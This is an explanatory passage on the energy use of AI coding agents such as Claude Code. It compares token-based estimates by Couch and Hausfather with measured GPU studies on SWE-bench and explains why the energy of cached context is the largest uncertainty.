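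Because every call includes the earlier conversation, the input adds up quickly. If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the 50th call contains 118,000 tokens, but the input across all 50 calls totals 3.45 million. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as chats about code, mainly because of this input. Token use is also hard to predict. Two runs of the same prompt can differ 30-fold in tokens, according to earlier work cited in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026).

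Providers avoid reprocessing the same text by keeping the model's cache of intermediate results between calls. Cached tokens skip prefill, but the accelerators must still read the stored results from memory for every new output token.

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, tested this by sending the same prompts to open models twice. In two of the models, prefill on the second run took at most 9% of its original time, but the time per output token changed by no more than 2%. With 93,000 tokens of context, reading the stored results took 45% of the time per output token in gpt-oss-20b and 68% in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 1–3% with about 1,000 tokens. The experiment measured time, not energy.

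### What the user's log records

An agent can also pass part of a job to a helper agent, which has its own context and makes its own model calls. The user's log records some of these parts of the work more fully than others.

| Part of the work | What Claude Code's logs contain |
|---|---|
| Model calls | Model name, time and four token counts: fresh input, input newly stored in the cache, cached input and output |
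| Tool runs | The commands, but not the energy of the computer that ran them |
| Helper agents | Full counts in separate files, but only the last call in the main log |
| Provider's servers | Nothing about hardware, location, batch size or energy |

The token counts are exact billing records, but they are easy to add up wrongly. The log repeats a call's counts on several lines, so adding every line roughly doubles the total. Vartziotis and colleagues found 6.0 million tokens in the main logs for 106 jobs that one engineer's agent passed to helpers, but 59.8 million in the helpers' own files. Correcting for the missing helper calls raised their energy estimate by only about 5%, because helpers did a small part of the work and mostly used Anthropic's small Haiku model.

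### The Couch and Hausfather estimates

Couch, a software developer, often runs two or three agents at once. The median session used 592,439 tokens across 24 model calls, five of which followed typed messages and 19 tool runs.

To convert tokens into energy, Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a GPT-4o query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens. Couch then assumed that energy follows Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for output as for fresh input, and a tenth as high for cached input:

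Energy per million fresh tokens = 40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 Wh

The resulting factors are 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and 39 Wh per million cached input tokens. Input newly stored in the cache costs 25% more than other fresh input, so Couch counts it as 490 Wh per million tokens. Couch chose the 100,000-token query to be pessimistic, and using Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token query would have halved all the factors. The factors are also based on GPT-4o, whereas most of Couch's recent usage was of Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

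With these factors, the median session used 41 Wh and the median day used 1,300 Wh, about 32 times as much. This suggests that a few long sessions account for much of a day's energy use.

The climate researcher Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code use in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, of which 96% were cached input and about 0.4% were output. His central estimate is 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290 Wh). His median session used about 600 Wh.

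Hausfather took his main factors from the token-based method in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), by Bistline and colleagues at the company Watershed. He set a cached token at 10% of the energy of a fresh one, with 1% and 25% as bounds. He also tried Couch's factors and those of the tool claude-carbon, and every result fell between about 70 and 330 kWh. All three methods put a cached token at about 10% of a fresh one, a ratio that matches Anthropic's price list. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that 10% is right, although Hausfather calls the methods independent.

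Hausfather's median session used 15 times as much energy as Couch's, mainly because it had 17 times as many tokens, about ten million. Couch's session used 69 Wh per million tokens and Hausfather's about 60 Wh.

Bahi uses Hausfather's 150 Wh as the energy of one task delegated to an agent, but that figure is an average per typed prompt. A task can take several prompts, and some prompts may only approve the next step. Hausfather also says his prompts used about 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. This ratio compares a mean with a median, so it probably overstates the difference.

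Agents could become a very large electrical load. If a billion people each ran ten tasks a day at 150 Wh per task, the average draw would be 62.5 GW, nearly as much as Gartner forecasts for all data centres in 2026.

### An example with Couch's factors

The example task has 20,000 output tokens, 200,000 fresh input tokens and 5 million cached input tokens. The table varies only the energy per cached token.

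| Energy of a cached token, relative to a fresh one | Output | Fresh input | Cached input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 Wh | 78 Wh | 19.5 Wh | 137 Wh |
| 10% (Couch's factor) | 39 Wh | 78 Wh | 195 Wh | 312 Wh |
| 25% | 39 Wh | 78 Wh | 487.5 Wh | 605 Wh |

Cached input accounts for 14% of the total in the top row and 81% in the bottom row. Doubling the output factor would add only 39 Wh.

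### Measured agents on open models

Three studies from 2026 measured agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent has to write a fix that passes the project's tests.

| Study | Model and set-up | Energy counted | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentStop* | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on a consumer device | Processor and GPU | 3.0 Wh (failed runs) |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one agent | GPU, minus idle power | 2.9 Wh |
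| Cho and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, one agent | GPU, minus idle power | 16 Wh |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, several agents (HyperAgent) | GPU, minus idle power | 34 Wh |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, one agent | Whole server | 830 Wh |

These results span 3 to 830 Wh, so they do not narrow Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh. Even the two single-agent tests of 27-billion-parameter models differ 52-fold. Including the whole server explains a factor of 1.8, and longer output explains a further factor of 3.3. The remaining factor of about nine probably comes from different GPUs, 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, and the power the GPUs drew while the tools were running.

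Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time, so nothing else used the server during those waits. Each task took about 35 minutes, and each output token used 63 times as much energy as when the same server handled a busy stream of chat requests. At that lower rate, the task would have used 13 Wh. A commercial service can serve other users while an agent runs a test, but the agent's long context takes up memory and limits how many requests the server can process together. The real figure for this model is therefore probably between 13 Wh and the measured value.

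Success rates also affect the comparison. The agent in *AgentStop* (2026) solved 18.8% of the tasks. If its successful runs used as much energy as its failed ones, it used about 16 Wh per solved task.

The most useful evidence on cached tokens comes from *Long Live the Librarian!* by Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026). They recorded GPU energy and token counts for each model call, then fitted an energy value to each kind of token. The 27-billion-parameter model used 976 Wh per million output tokens, 9.4 Wh per million fresh input tokens and 0.57 Wh per million cached tokens. Across their three combinations of model and GPU, a cached token used 4–8% as much energy as a fresh one, close to the 10% that Couch and Hausfather assumed.

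But output used 30 to 100 times as much energy per token as fresh input, not five times. With the fitted values, the example task would use about 24 Wh of GPU energy, 80% of it for output. Cho and colleagues' multi-agent system used twice as much energy as their single agent, despite processing fewer tokens in total, because it produced more output.

These ratios may not hold in a commercial service. Cho and colleagues appear to have run one request at a time, since a GPU's energy counter can't separate simultaneous requests. Processing requests in large batches reduces the energy per output token, but the GPU still has to read each request's context separately, so cached context would account for a larger share of the energy.

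Sustainable AI Group, using its CLEER method, estimates that a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session. That ratio is specific to the sessions chosen for the comparison, so it can't be used to confirm either analyst's watt-hour figure.

### Why cached context is the largest unknown

Vartziotis and colleagues applied two estimation methods to ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code use. The log contained 0.99 billion tokens, 95% of them cached. EcoLogits, which ignores input tokens, gave about 10 kWh. Their own model, which accounts for reading cached context, gave 248 kWh. Over the engineer's 752 tasks, the two estimates average 13 Wh and 330 Wh per task.

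The higher figure is uncertain too. The researchers calibrated their model on requests with 500 input tokens, but the median request in the log had about 153,000 tokens of context. They also had to guess the size of Anthropic's models, and varying that guess alone gives a range of 105 to 585 kWh. They think their results are towards the high end of what is plausible.

| Basis | Energy per million cached tokens | Relative to fresh input |
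|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 0 | |
| Cho and colleagues, measured on a 27B model | 0.57 Wh | 6% |
| Couch, from prices | 39 Wh | 10% |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, modelled | about 220 Wh | about 50% |

The figure in the last row comes from the difference between their totals with and without cached context. It is twice Hausfather's upper bound of 25%, so his range may be too narrow.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the energy of a cached token as a fixed number. The accelerators read the stored context once for each output token, so they read it ten times as often in a call that writes 400 tokens as in one that writes 40. The energy used for these reads therefore depends on context length multiplied by output length. Cho and colleagues' fit has no term for this product, so it probably assigns some of the energy of reading context to output tokens.

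The uncertainty also affects practical advice. In Vartziotis and colleagues' model, starting a new session for every task would save up to 61% of the energy, but EcoLogits shows no saving. Dropping context in the middle of a task can increase energy use. When Cho and colleagues removed all but the five most recent tool results, GPU energy rose by 11–54% because the agents had to search again for the information they had lost.

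No provider discloses the energy of reading cached context. Anthropic could measure it by running a model on its production servers at a normal load and varying the cached context from, say, 10,000 to 200,000 tokens while keeping the output length fixed. The rise in server energy would come from the extra context, and repeating the test with shorter and longer outputs would show how that rise depends on output length. The total should also include the energy for keeping caches in memory between calls, which Vartziotis and colleagues leave out.
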